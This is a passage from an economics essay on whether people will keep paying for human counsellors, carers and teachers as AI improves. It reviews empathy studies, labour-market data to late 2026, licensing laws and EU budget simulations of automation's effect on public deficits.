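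In the model, human services are also a luxury. In one of Trammell's examples, a person with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys no human services.

### The cost of an hour with a person

Time spent with a person is also time not spent on something else, and machines may keep improving the alternatives. In another version of Trammell's model, spending all of one's time with humans is worth 1, and spending it all on machine-made goods is worth *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)), where *N* is their quality. Once the second value exceeds 1, people stop using human services, even free ones. Similarly, Trammell expects that rich people who prefer a driverless taxi would turn down a free ride with a human driver.

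In this version, the choice is all or nothing because the tenth hour with a person is worth as much as the first. In practice, people might give up most of their hours with humans and keep a few that matter to them. A weekly 50-minute counselling session takes up less than 1 percent of a client's waking hours, so better films are unlikely to crowd it out. A much better AI counsellor might, since the client could spend the same 50 minutes with it.

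The argument is weaker for physical care. A person who needs help with washing has to spend the time whether a carer or a robot does it, unless the robot is much faster.

### Singers or nurses

Trammell also argues from history that people find new things to buy as they grow richer. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. After a thousand years of growth, people still spend almost none of their income on singers.

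In the comments on the April essay, Imas replied that singers are a poor guide to the relational sector, which also includes care, education, therapy and hospitality. These services employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas expects AI to take over the impersonal parts of such jobs, leaving the personal part as the main thing people pay for. Trammell accepted that if services such as medicine count as partly relational, the relational share of spending may have risen a lot.

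But most of those 50 million jobs would exist even if nobody cared whether a human did them, because until recently only humans could. Live music is a clearer test, since people can buy recordings but still pay far more for concerts. People can value a few hours of human presence highly and still spend little on it in total, though. By Trammell's figures, arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of American national output.

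Imas and Trammell also interpret the same evidence differently. Both cite a 2023 study by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods and services. But labour's share of national income fell as the country grew richer, because new technology favoured capital. Imas emphasises that the rich could buy machine-made clothes but often choose handmade ones. Trammell answers that the medieval rich also spent more than the poor on human services, and that their spending predicted poorly what people would buy once they had cars and phones.

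Imas and Trammell disagree less about the outcome than this suggests. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall but expects it to remain substantial. Trammell expects it to approach zero in the long run, but told Patel that it "could go either way". For counselling and teaching, much depends on whether clients regard a good AI as the same product as a human. Researchers can study this now.

### When only the label changes

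In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the value of a human source by changing only who people believed had written a reply. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a human or AI. They rated replies with the human label as more empathic and supportive, and reported better feelings after reading them. Their ratings fell if they suspected that AI had helped the supposed human.

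According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that mainly showed understanding got almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as human or AI. The human label helped when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. Tutoring may therefore lose less than counselling when AI takes over, because a pupil who is stuck on fractions mostly needs someone to understand the mistake.

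Many participants also chose to wait for a human when they could have had an AI reply immediately. Some waited just to have a human read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. This is unusually direct evidence of a human-intrinsic service, because the reader gave them only attention. Waiting is also better evidence than a rating because participants gave up time, though that time is hard to convert into a price.

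### Choosing a human and preferring the AI's reply

People don't necessarily get a better reply when they choose a human. In four studies for *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let 691 people choose between accurately labelled human and AI replies. In the first three, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, then chose a human or an AI reply and rated it. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

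| Situation | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | Student research assistants | 57% | 0.9 |
| Imagined | Student research assistants | 58% | 0.8 |
| Imagined | Crisis responders and other highly rated writers | 62% | 0.2 |
| Participants' own | People recruited online | 58% | 0.3 |

The preference for humans was consistent but modest. In the first and last studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. AI's lead in the ratings shrank when better writers supplied the human replies, which suggests that the human's skill matters a lot. Participants rated AI replies only when they had chosen AI, so they may have picked it for situations where they expected it to do well.

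*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that had a similar result without letting people choose. People felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the replies were accurately labelled. AI wrote better replies, but people marked them down for coming from AI, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

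All of these studies involve short exchanges with strangers, and longer use could strengthen or weaken the preference for a human. A client who has seen the same counsellor for six months may value that person far more than a stranger who writes one kind message, but a client might also become attached to an AI in that time.

### What people pay for

People who prefer a human at equal prices may not choose one when the human costs much more. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market with real money to test whether people would pay extra for human work. Their 1,025 American participants designed or bought simple computer games. Human designers gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions and tested the game between rounds. For the AI-only games, a language model wrote a single instruction and could not test or improve the result. Buyers then stated how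 much they would pay, up to $1, to play the new game instead of a plain version.

In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those by human amateurs. In a later study, designers who worked in creative industries expected to beat the AI, but their games also sold for less.

Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference. The AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either. But the reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way, so the experiment can't rule out a modest premium for human work.

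The human games were also partly made by AI, and buyers knew it. If slight AI involvement spoils the appeal of human work, as it seemed to in the art auction, these games were a poor test of that appeal. A game's designer is also absent when someone plays it, whereas a counsellor's presence is part of the service. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that buyers might pay more for the work of someone they know.

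The evidence on care and teaching comes from a survey rather than from data on what people buy. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person considered one task from each area. The table shows some of the answers for mental health and learning.

| | Mental health and emotional support | Learning and skills | All nine areas |
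|---|---|---|---|
| Want AI to do none of the task | 32% | 10% | 16% |
| Trust in AI (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Median one-time payment for AI | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| Median monthly payment for AI | $2 | $5 | $5 |

Respondents were least willing to hand over mental health tasks to AI, and in 44 percent of cases they would pay nothing for a one-time AI service. They were much more comfortable with AI for learning. Most respondents (62 percent) viewed AI positively, so the general public may be more reluctant.

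These amounts are what people would pay for AI, not what they would pay to keep a human. Someone might offer nothing because they distrust AI, don't need support or can already use a chatbot for free. The payments were also hypothetical, and one respondent offered $200,000 for a single service.

When respondents in this survey wanted human involvement, many meant their own rather than a professional's. Of the usable answers about how AI should help with emotional distress, 92 percent asked for some kind of assistance or collaboration, such as having AI act as a sounding board. A person who uses AI in this way keeps control without paying a counsellor.

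### Preference, payment and benefit

People who say in a survey that they prefer a human might still buy AI, because answering the survey doesn't require them to pay for the human. People can also be wrong about what will help them. In the Stockholm trial, most people expected more from a human therapist, but being told that AI wrote the feedback made no measurable difference to how much they improved.

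People probably prefer humans partly because they believe humans do a better job. Those who pay for a human tutor because they think AI teaches badly may change their minds after a few good lessons from an AI. People who want a human to know what they are going through may still prefer one, however good AI becomes. Only this second group protects human work from AI competition in the long run, and most of these studies can't show how large it is.

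Whether people keep buying human services also depends on how their willingness to pay changes over time. Suppose a counselling session costs £60 with a human and almost nothing with AI. A client who would pay up to £80 extra for the human chooses the human. After 35 years of wage growth at 2 percent a year, the human session costs £120.

If the client's income has also doubled and the extra they would pay for a human has risen in proportion, the limit is now £160 and they still choose the human. If the income elasticity of that extra payment is only 0.5, the limit is about £113 and they switch to AI, because they would pay more than before but the cost has risen faster. Imas's argument therefore requires the extra people will pay for human contact to keep up with wages as they grow richer.

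In public services and insured medicine, the government or an insurer pays most of the bill and decides which kind of treatment to fund. A patient who would pay £113 towards treatment by a human may therefore never get to choose it.

### Pricing the human part of each task

Imas proposes measuring the demand for humans one task at a time. A doctor talks to patients, fills in insurance forms and calls drug companies, and patients may care whether a human does some of these tasks but not others. In the interview with Patel, Imas suggested a *conjoint analysis*, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in a few features and in price. Their choices show how much each feature is worth to them. Researchers could compare a fully automated service with one in which a human does a single task, such as delivering the diagnosis.

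The table shows how this might work for a counselling session that takes 90 minutes of staff time at £40 an hour. The amounts the client would pay are invented.

| Task | Staff time | Cost of using a human | What the client would pay to keep the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and scheduling | 30 minutes | £20 | £0 |
| Explaining and reviewing exercises | 30 minutes | £20 | £10 |
| Talking about the client's week | 30 minutes | £20 | £35 |

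If the clinic offered only all-human or all-AI sessions, this client would choose AI, because the human would cost £60 more but be worth only £45 more to them. But the client would pay £20 extra to keep the human for the last half-hour. That mixed session would use two thirds less staff time than an all-human one, enough to offset about 55 years of wage growth at 2 percent a year.

The value of a combination of tasks might not equal the sum of their separate values. A counsellor who hasn't seen a client's exercises may have a less useful conversation with the client about their week, so researchers should test combinations of tasks as well. They would also need to tell people how well the AI version works, or let them try it first. Otherwise people's answers would reflect their guesses about the AI's quality as well as the value they place on human presence.

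A clinic could test whether people will pay for a human by giving each new client of an online course £100 to spend or keep. It could then offer them weekly feedback from a therapist instead of AI, at a randomly chosen price. The share who bought at each price would show how strong the demand for human feedback was. Because the prices were random, the clinic could also see whether human feedback helped by comparing the symptoms of clients offered low prices with those of clients offered high prices. If it didn't help, the clinic could tell clients so and offer the same choice again, to see how many would still pay for a human.

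## Would there be fewer jobs in care, teaching and counselling, or more?

Even if clients will pay extra for a human counsellor, a clinic may need fewer counsellors once AI does part of the work. It may instead need more if cheaper treatment brings in people who now go without. In the United States, jobs in health and social care grew about four times as fast as jobs overall in the year to October 2026, while jobs in education fell slightly. AI probably had little to do with either change.

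### What decides the number of jobs

The number of jobs depends on how much work AI takes over, how many more people use the service when it gets cheaper, and whether the law requires a person to provide it. Suppose a town's clinics treat 1,000 clients a year and each client needs 10 hours of staff time. If a full-time counsellor has 1,000 hours a year for clients, the clinics need 10 counsellors. The table shows what could happen if AI halved the staff time per client.

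| Situation | Clients per year | Staff hours per client | Counsellors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Demand stays the same | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Another 1,000 people are waiting, but nobody new joins the list | 2,000, then 1,000 | 5 | 10, then 5 |
| 2,500 people want treatment every year | 2,500 | 5 | 12.5 |

A long waiting list protects jobs only if people keep joining it. A backlog of 1,000 people would keep all ten counsellors busy for a year, after which the clinics would need only five. If 2,500 people want treatment every year, the clinics would have to hire more counsellors, and somebody would have to pay them. If the budget is fixed, the clinics would keep their ten counsellors and treat 2,000 people a year.

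Where clients pay for themselves, halving the price creates jobs only if it more than doubles the number of clients. That requires a price elasticity of demand above one. Bastani and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.67 for European public services. If that figure applied here, halving the price would bring in about 59 percent more clients, and clinics would need eight counsellors for every ten they have now.

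Demand has more room to grow in some services than in others. Many people who could benefit from counselling get none. The number of frail old people is rising in most rich countries, so more people will need care whatever it costs. But nearly all children already go to school, so cheaper teaching can't bring in many more pupils. Demand for teaching could grow only if schools gave each pupil more attention, for example by teaching in smaller groups.

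AI has so far saved much less than half of anyone's time. The average American clinician who adopted an AI note-taker saved 2.6 percent of their time, so a clinic that saw 2.7 percent more patients would need as many clinicians as before.

### Call centres

Call-centre staff also talk to people, but much of their work is routine, and employers can usually decide for themselves how many to employ. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, so each problem took 13 percent less staff time. That is enough to offset about seven years of wage growth at 2 percent a year.

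Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The AI assistant also seemed to help agents learn the job. If counselling worked the same way, trainees would gain the most from AI and senior therapists might do better without it.

The study first appeared in 2023, so its AI was much weaker than today's. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, suggest that AI may help support agents only briefly before replacing them. In chess, a person working with a program could once beat a person or a program alone, but the programs soon improved so much that the person added nothing.

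Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, has tried replacing support staff with a chatbot. In early 2024 it announced that the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The average conversation took two minutes instead of 11, and customers came back with the same problem 25 percent less often, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025 Klarna started hiring support staff again, and Finextra described this as an admission that people often still want to talk to a human.

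Klarna still uses the chatbot. By November 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In February 2026 he described a two-tier system in which AI handles basic questions and people provide a "VIP" service, according to CX Foundation (2026). Klarna now recruits some of these people from its own customers, who take on support work the way Uber drivers take on rides.

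All these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public for part of this period. In an interview reported by CX Dive, Siemiatkowski said that nobody had lost a job, because the agents worked for outside contractors, who moved them to other clients' calls. Contractors can do that when one client automates, but not when all their clients do. Klarna has also cut its own workforce from 7,000 to 3,000 and expects to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030.

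Klarna's support work resembles the case in the table where demand stays the same. Its customers often asked simple questions, such as whether they had paid, and few people will contact a lender more often because it can answer them more cheaply. In the United States, employment in business support services, the industry that includes call centres, fell by 3.3 percent in the year to October 2026. AI may be only part of the reason, since the industry also includes other office services and companies can move calls abroad.

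### When AI takes the easy tasks or the hard ones

AI can also change who is able to do a job and how much it pays. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of clerk who both lost routine work to computers. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

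Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks remained. Software took over the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problems that need training to solve. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so those who could were paid more. Inventory clerks lost their hardest tasks, such as calculating prices, and kept counting and stocking. More people could then do the job, and the extra competition held down pay. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example. Satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets much less valuable, so more people became drivers and drivers' earnings fell.

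Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They measured how much expertise each task requires by the words in official job descriptions, on the theory that specialised tasks need specialised vocabulary. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 percent and its employment tended to fall. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, as one would expect if there was less work to do.

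Another possible explanation for the decline in accounting clerks, which Autor and Thompson acknowledge, is that companies didn't want much more bookkeeping when it became cheaper. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of demand above one, which is a strong assumption for services like counselling and care. If the elasticity is below one, automating routine work could reduce employment even if the remaining work were no harder to learn.

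### Therapists, teaching assistants and care workers

For therapists, AI has so far mostly taken over easy tasks, such as writing notes. On Autor and Thompson's account, this should make therapists' work more specialised and better paid. But licensing requirements limit entry to the profession, and they are the same whether or not AI writes the notes. American counsellors usually need a master's degree and a few thousand hours of supervised practice to get a full licence.

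AI could also make it harder to enter the profession by treating the mild cases that trainees learn on. Trainees would then struggle to complete their supervised hours, and fewer would qualify. Autor and Thompson expect professions to find substitutes for lost entry-level work, as medicine has with residencies and aviation with flight simulators. Simulated clients could give trainees useful practice, but they would help trainees qualify only if licensing boards counted those hours.

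The effect on pay would reverse if AI did the hard part of therapy. Limbic's software for CBT sessions, for example, does some of the clinical reasoning. Someone with a few months' training might run a session by following its advice. If the law allowed it, many more people could then offer therapy, at lower pay.

The same task can be easy for one worker and hard for another. Explaining fractions is routine for a maths teacher but may be the most skilled thing a teaching assistant does. If an AI tutor takes this over, the teacher gains time for harder work, but the assistant is left to keep pupils working, and the assistant's job may become easier to enter and worse paid. Assistants could benefit instead if AI prepared good lessons and schools let assistants lead classes, but schools would probably do this to save on teachers' salaries.

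Care workers have fewer tasks that conversational AI could take over. The Australian care workers spent only 3 percent of their shifts on records. Sensors that detect when a resident is getting ill might matter more, because noticing this is one of the more skilled parts of the job. Losing that task could hold down pay, although in some places, such as Japan, care workers' pay has been so close to the minimum wage that it has little room to fall.

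Autor and Thompson's measure is also less reliable for care than for accounting. A description such as "comfort a frightened resident" contains no technical words, so the task would count as unskilled, even though some workers are far better at it than others. If robots took over lifting and washing, most of the remaining work would be of this kind. Whether it paid well would depend on whether employers could recognise who was good at it, which they can't do from a job description.

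### Laws that require a person

Regulation can stop a clinic or nursery from cutting staff even when technology would let it manage with fewer. Licensing laws reserve some work for people with particular qualifications, and staffing rules set a minimum number of workers for a given number of clients. In English nurseries, for example, one adult may look after at most three children under two, or five two-year-olds, however much software the nursery uses.

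Governments have changed staffing rules both with and without new technology. In September 2023 England raised the limit from four two-year-olds per staff member to five, which cut the minimum staff time per child by a fifth. Since 2024 Japan has let some care homes employ 0.9 workers for every three residents instead of one, if they use monitoring devices and similar technology and show that care has not suffered. Employing a tenth fewer staff would offset about five years of wage growth.

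Liability can keep a person involved in the work even where no law requires it. A psychologist who approves an AI's message can be sued for it or lose their licence. If a clinic removes the psychologist, the clinic or the software company becomes responsible for a bad message, and either may decide that paying a psychologist to review messages is cheaper than taking the risk.

Several American states have passed laws about AI therapy. An Illinois law of August 2025, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. A Nevada law, also passed in 2025, forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide mental health care.

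Other states allow more. A 2025 Utah law permits mental health chatbots but requires companies to tell users that the chatbot is not human, and restricts what companies do with users' data. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Such laws affect how companies sell AI therapy, but they don't require anyone to employ a therapist.

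The Illinois approach limits savings much more. In the earlier example of a 90-minute counselling session, AI that is allowed to do only the surrounding work can save at most a third of staff time. The town's clinics would then need about seven counsellors for their 1,000 clients, instead of five.

There would not necessarily be more jobs overall. To treat all 2,500 people who wanted help, the clinics would need about 17 counsellors rather than 12 or 13. If they could not afford or find 17, some of those people would go without. A rule requiring a human counsellor guarantees work for each client treated, but it also keeps the price high, which can reduce the number of clients.

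### Protection and access

The case for these laws is that clients often can't judge the service for themselves. Someone in a mental health crisis may not recognise bad advice, and a nursing home resident with dementia may be unable to complain about being left alone. Nobody knows how often therapy chatbots cause serious harm. A licensing board can stop a dangerous counsellor from practising. Staffing rules are crude, but they prevent owners from taking the easiest route to saving money, which is employing fewer people. They are also practical to enforce, because it is much easier for an inspector to count the staff in a nursery than to measure how well they look after the children.

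Critics argue that the same laws keep help from people who need it. Autor and Thompson make this case for medicine. If AI could diagnose complex conditions, nurse practitioners could do work now reserved for doctors, and rural areas that can't attract specialists would have better care. Doctors' pay might fall, and Autor and Thompson expect "medical guilds" to try to block the change. Therapists have a similar financial interest in laws against AI therapy, which is a reason to want other evidence that the laws help clients, though the laws may still be right.

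The Illinois law stops a company from selling a tested program as therapy without a licensed therapist, but it probably doesn't stop people from discussing their depression with a general-purpose chatbot that makes no claim to be therapy. Some people may therefore use a chatbot that nobody has tested for this purpose because they can't get the tested program.

There is a good case for caution while the evidence is this thin, especially for people at risk of suicide. But a ban that ignores trial results gives companies little reason to run trials. A state could instead allow a program for mild anxiety or depression once it had worked as well as therapists in a large trial, and require the company to report serious harm afterwards. Japan has a somewhat similar rule for care homes, which lowers the number of staff a home must employ once the home has shown that its care has not suffered.

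### Jobs and pay in late 2026

The latest detailed American figures, for October, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The table shows how employment changed over a year.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs outside farming | 158.41 million | 159.29 million | +0.6% |
| Health care and social assistance | 23.49 million | 24.00 million | +2.2% |
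| Home health care | 1.82 million | 1.90 million | +4.4% |
| Nursing and residential care | 3.44 million | 3.50 million | +1.5% |
| Offices of health practitioners other than doctors and dentists | 1.32 million | 1.37 million | +4.1% |
| Child care | 1.09 million | 1.08 million | −1.1% |
| Local government education | 8.24 million | 8.21 million | −0.4% |

Health care and social assistance provided nearly three fifths of all the jobs added. It includes every industry listed below it except education. The figures for offices of other practitioners cover physiotherapists and opticians as well as counsellors and psychologists, so they can't be used to track counselling alone.

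Health care added 17,000 jobs in November while total US employment fell by 6,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. That was well below health care's average of 31,000 a month over the year to September. But health care and social assistance together had gained 470,500 jobs in 12 months, according to official figures collected in Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026).

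Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that employment in health and social care in the United States, Britain and Japan grew three to four times as fast as total employment between the end of 2023 and September 2025. It attributes most of this to ageing populations and pandemic backlogs.

Pay in private education and health services has not kept up with prices or with private-sector pay overall. Average hourly pay in these services rose by 2.0 percent in the year to October, from $35.95 to $36.67, while pay across all private employers rose by 3.1 percent and prices rose by about 3.7 percent. The pay figures leave out public school teachers, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts under government.

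Hiring more low-paid workers may explain a small part of the difference. Employment grew fast in home health care and in services for individuals and families, which include help for older and disabled people at home. But even if workers in those two industries earned half as much as everyone else in private education and health, their growing numbers would have lowered average pay growth by only about 0.25 percentage points, out of a gap of 1.1.

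Rising employment and lagging pay are also what Autor and Thompson would expect if AI had taken over the hardest tasks. But AI in these services has mostly taken over notes and other routine work, which should have the opposite effect. A more likely reason is that governments and insurers pay for much of this work and have held down what they pay.

AI's effects are hard to find in the wider labour market too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe them as "small and somewhat mixed". They see some signs of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but think most of the change is still to come. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, and AI has improved considerably since.

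AI probably did not cause the fall in education jobs either. In the school trials of AI tutors, teachers worked as many hours as before, so schools have had little chance to use the technology to cut staff. Falling pupil numbers and tighter budgets are more likely causes.

### Why both explanations predict more jobs

Growing employment in care doesn't prove either that AI is not replacing people or that cost disease is continuing. With cost disease, employment in a service can grow because each client still needs as many staff hours as before.

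Employment can also grow because a service becomes more productive. If many people need counselling and can't get it, a clinic that spends less time on each client may hire more counsellors to treat those it used to turn away. An ageing population would add jobs whether or not productivity rises.

To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how many clients the staff serve and how well those clients do. If employment rises by 2.2 percent and staff time per client stays the same, the number of clients also rises by 2.2 percent. If AI has cut staff time per client by a tenth, the same rise in employment lets staff serve 13.6 percent more clients. Waiting lists should then shrink, unless even more people come forward, and the labour cost per client should rise more slowly than wages.

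Pay is weaker evidence. Cost disease requires wages in care to keep up with wages elsewhere over the long run. They did not in the past year, but one year is too short to show much. Sweden's experience suggests that employers who let pay lag may eventually be unable to fill jobs. Employment could then stop growing even while demand for care kept rising.

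## What would this mean for public budgets and for who gets human attention?

European governments fund most health care and schooling from taxes, so taxpayers pay more when these services become more expensive. Growth from AI may not make the services easier to fund. In simulations of the European Union, automation raised output by 12 percent but increased the public deficit by nearly 1 percent of output. More income went to the owners of machines, who pay less tax on that income than workers pay on their wages. If governments respond by limiting services, human teachers and therapists may mainly serve people who can pay privately.

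### How a deficit can grow with the economy

Rising productivity lets a society as a whole afford more expensive services, as Baumol argued in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Baumol’s Cost Disease Comes to Britain*. But a government can spend only what it taxes or borrows, so what it can afford also depends on who receives the extra income.

European governments tax income from work more heavily than income from capital, such as machines and buildings. Bastani and colleagues put the average EU tax rates in 2023 at 37.0 percent for work and 19.6 percent for capital. When a machine takes over a task, some of the income from that task goes to the machine's owner instead of a worker. At those rates, the government loses 17.4 cents of tax on every euro that shifts from the worker to the owner.

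In their main scenario, Bastani and colleagues assume that machines take over another 5 percentage points of tasks in the market and 2.5 points in public services. They simulate two possible government responses. The government could provide as much health care, schooling and other services as people would choose if they paid the full cost themselves, or exactly as much as before. The table applies their results to an economy that starts with a total income of €100.

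| | Before | Services grow with demand | Services stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | €100 | €112.6 | €114.3 |
| Income from work | €51.9 | €53.3 | €53.3 |
| Income from capital | €48.1 | €59.3 | €61.0 |
| Average tax rate on this income | 28.6% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Public services as a share of total income | 18.3% | 18.4% | 16.2% |
| Change in deficit (share of total income) | – | 0.87 points worse | 1.54 points better |

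If services grow with demand, income tax revenue rises by about 9 percent, but spending on public services rises by 13 percent. The resulting deterioration in public finances is about two thirds as large as the increase in age-related spending that the European Commission projects for the EU between 2022 and 2070.

If services stay the same, government spending on them rises only with their unit cost, by 1.5 percent, while the economy grows by 14 percent. The budget improves and private consumption rises by 17 percent, but nobody gets any extra teaching or nursing. A government could instead expand services by 7.3 percent without worsening the deficit, though people would want 11.3 percent.

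### Why cost disease adds so little

When services grow with demand, lost tax revenue accounts for 0.79 points of the budget deterioration and the rising cost of services for only 0.09. The cost of services adds little because they become only 1.5 percent more expensive relative to goods, they make up less than a fifth of the economy, and people want slightly less of them at the higher price. Meanwhile, about 4.5 percent of total income moves from workers to owners of capital, and the government loses 17.4 percent of the amount that moves.

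Cost disease would matter more over a longer period, as machines kept improving. If wages grew 2 percent a year, a service with no productivity growth would double in price relative to goods in 35 years. If the price of services doubled in this way, public services would take 22 percent of total income instead of 18.3 percent, under the same demand formula. That increase would be far larger than the loss of tax revenue in the main scenario.

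Automating public services faster does not help the budget if those services grow with demand. When machines take over an extra 5 points of the tasks in both sectors, the deficit worsens by 0.92 points instead of 0.87. The cost of services rises less, but wages stay the same and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. A government could therefore reduce cost disease in its schools and hospitals and still have a slightly larger deficit. Faster automation does help if the quantity of services is fixed, improving the budget by 1.78 points instead of 1.54.

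If AI makes teachers and nurses more productive without taking over their tasks, the deficit shrinks under either response, because services cost less and income doesn't shift from workers to the owners of machines.

### What the result depends on

How much the deficit worsens depends mostly on the difference between the two tax rates. It worsens by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the difference is about 7 percentage points, and by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the difference is 29. A government could narrow the difference by taxing capital more. For the EU as a whole, raising the rate on capital from 19.6 to about 21.3 percent would keep the deficit from worsening if the increase did not reduce investment. Andersen and Kreiner (2017), whom Bastani and colleagues cite, similarly found that a government facing cost disease could maintain its services without making any household worse off,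 but average tax rates would have to rise at every income level.

Slower growth in pensions and other cash benefits could reverse the result. These benefits amount to 17.6 percent of output, and the main scenario assumes that they grow as fast as the economy. If they rise only as fast as wages, their share of output falls by about 1.5 points, and if they rise only with prices, by about 2 points. Either fall would more than cancel the 0.87-point deterioration, but pensioners would bear the cost because their incomes would fall behind the rest of the economy.

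The deficit would worsen much more if foreign investors owned all the new machines and paid no tax on them in Europe. It would rise by 2.9 percent of output, whether or not services grew. Taxing the machines where they operate would reduce that increase to 0.8 percent of output if services grew with demand and 0.2 percent if they stayed the same.

Bastani and colleagues also assume that everyone who loses work to a machine finds another job. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) instead model workers who have to search for jobs in other occupations, in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. Unemployment reaches 12 percent, as the economist Diane Coyle notes in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy,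 2026). Unemployed people pay less tax and need more benefits, though growth that fast would also bring in a lot of revenue.

In a wide range of Bastani and colleagues' scenarios, which they do not present as forecasts, growth pays for some extra public services, but fewer than people would want. If people want public services to grow along with their incomes, someone has to pay more tax or accept less of something else.

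### Who pays to keep people employed

Concern about unemployment also leads some people to welcome expensive human services. Imas credits this argument to the AI researcher Saffron Huang, who imagines a future in which machines make goods cheap and people spend most of their money on services led by humans. The money spent on a human teacher is also the teacher's pay, so Imas calls the high cost of such services "a labor market solution". Coyle also expects value to shift towards human relationships as AI becomes cheap. She points out that electricity transformed the economy, but generating it accounts for only about 2 percent of Britain's national output.

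Whether the high cost is also a budget problem depends on who buys the service. If households pay for their own counselling, the government pays nothing and collects tax on the counsellor's wages. If the government pays, the tax it gets back covers little of the cost. Under Bastani and colleagues' formula, moving 1 percent of total income from private consumption to public services raises the deficit by about 1.14 percent of income. The government pays for the services and loses consumption tax worth 0.196 percent of income. It also collects extra income tax, because services employ more people per euro than other industries do, but this amounts to only 0.055 percent of income.

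This calculation assumes full employment, so it can't test Huang's argument, which is about people who might otherwise have no work. Suppose a counsellor costs the government €40,000 a year, of which €14,800 comes back in tax at the average EU rate. If the counsellor would otherwise have earned the same in a factory, the government would have collected that tax anyway, so hiring them costs the full €40,000. If they would otherwise have been unemployed on benefits of €15,000, the government gains the tax and saves the benefits, so hiring them costs about €10,000. Huang's argument is therefore much stronger in an economy where AI has left many people without work.

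In such an economy, however, fewer households could pay for human services themselves. One reader of Imas's essay objected that it assumes the gains from AI will reach the whole population, which the reader thought more likely in Europe than in the United States. Even in Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, where everyone has a job, income from work rises by 2.8 percent while income from capital rises by 23 percent.

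Spending on human work could also benefit only a few workers. In the Forethought essay, Trammell suggests that labour might keep less than 5 percent of national income, or that most of labour's share might go to a few top entertainers. Such concentration is less likely in counselling and care, because a therapist can see only a few clients a day, while a singer can perform for millions of people at once.

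Imas limits the argument to rich countries, where rising incomes could pay for the change. Countries that make goods for richer ones may lose that work to machines before their own people can afford many human services.

### Who keeps a human

If governments limit public services, richer people can buy more for themselves. Bastani and colleagues expect that some of the unmet demand could lead to more privately paid services. Richer families might then keep human teachers and therapists while everyone else gets software.

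Private demand can also leave less care for people who rely on public services. Suppose a town has 100 counsellors, 80 in public clinics and 20 in private practice, and private demand doubles. If higher fees draw 20 counsellors from the public clinics, those clinics can see a quarter fewer people and may offer software to those they can no longer see. The town could train more counsellors, but that takes years, and the public clinics would have to match private pay to keep them.

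So far, software doesn't seem to work equally well for all pupils, which would make a two-tier service more harmful. Strong pupils gained most from Gemini in Sierra Leone, and many children elsewhere ignored their AI tutors. A school that replaced staff with software would therefore probably do most harm to pupils who were already behind. It is also unclear how well software would work for people with severe depression, whom the Stockholm trial excluded.

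### People who have no human to lose

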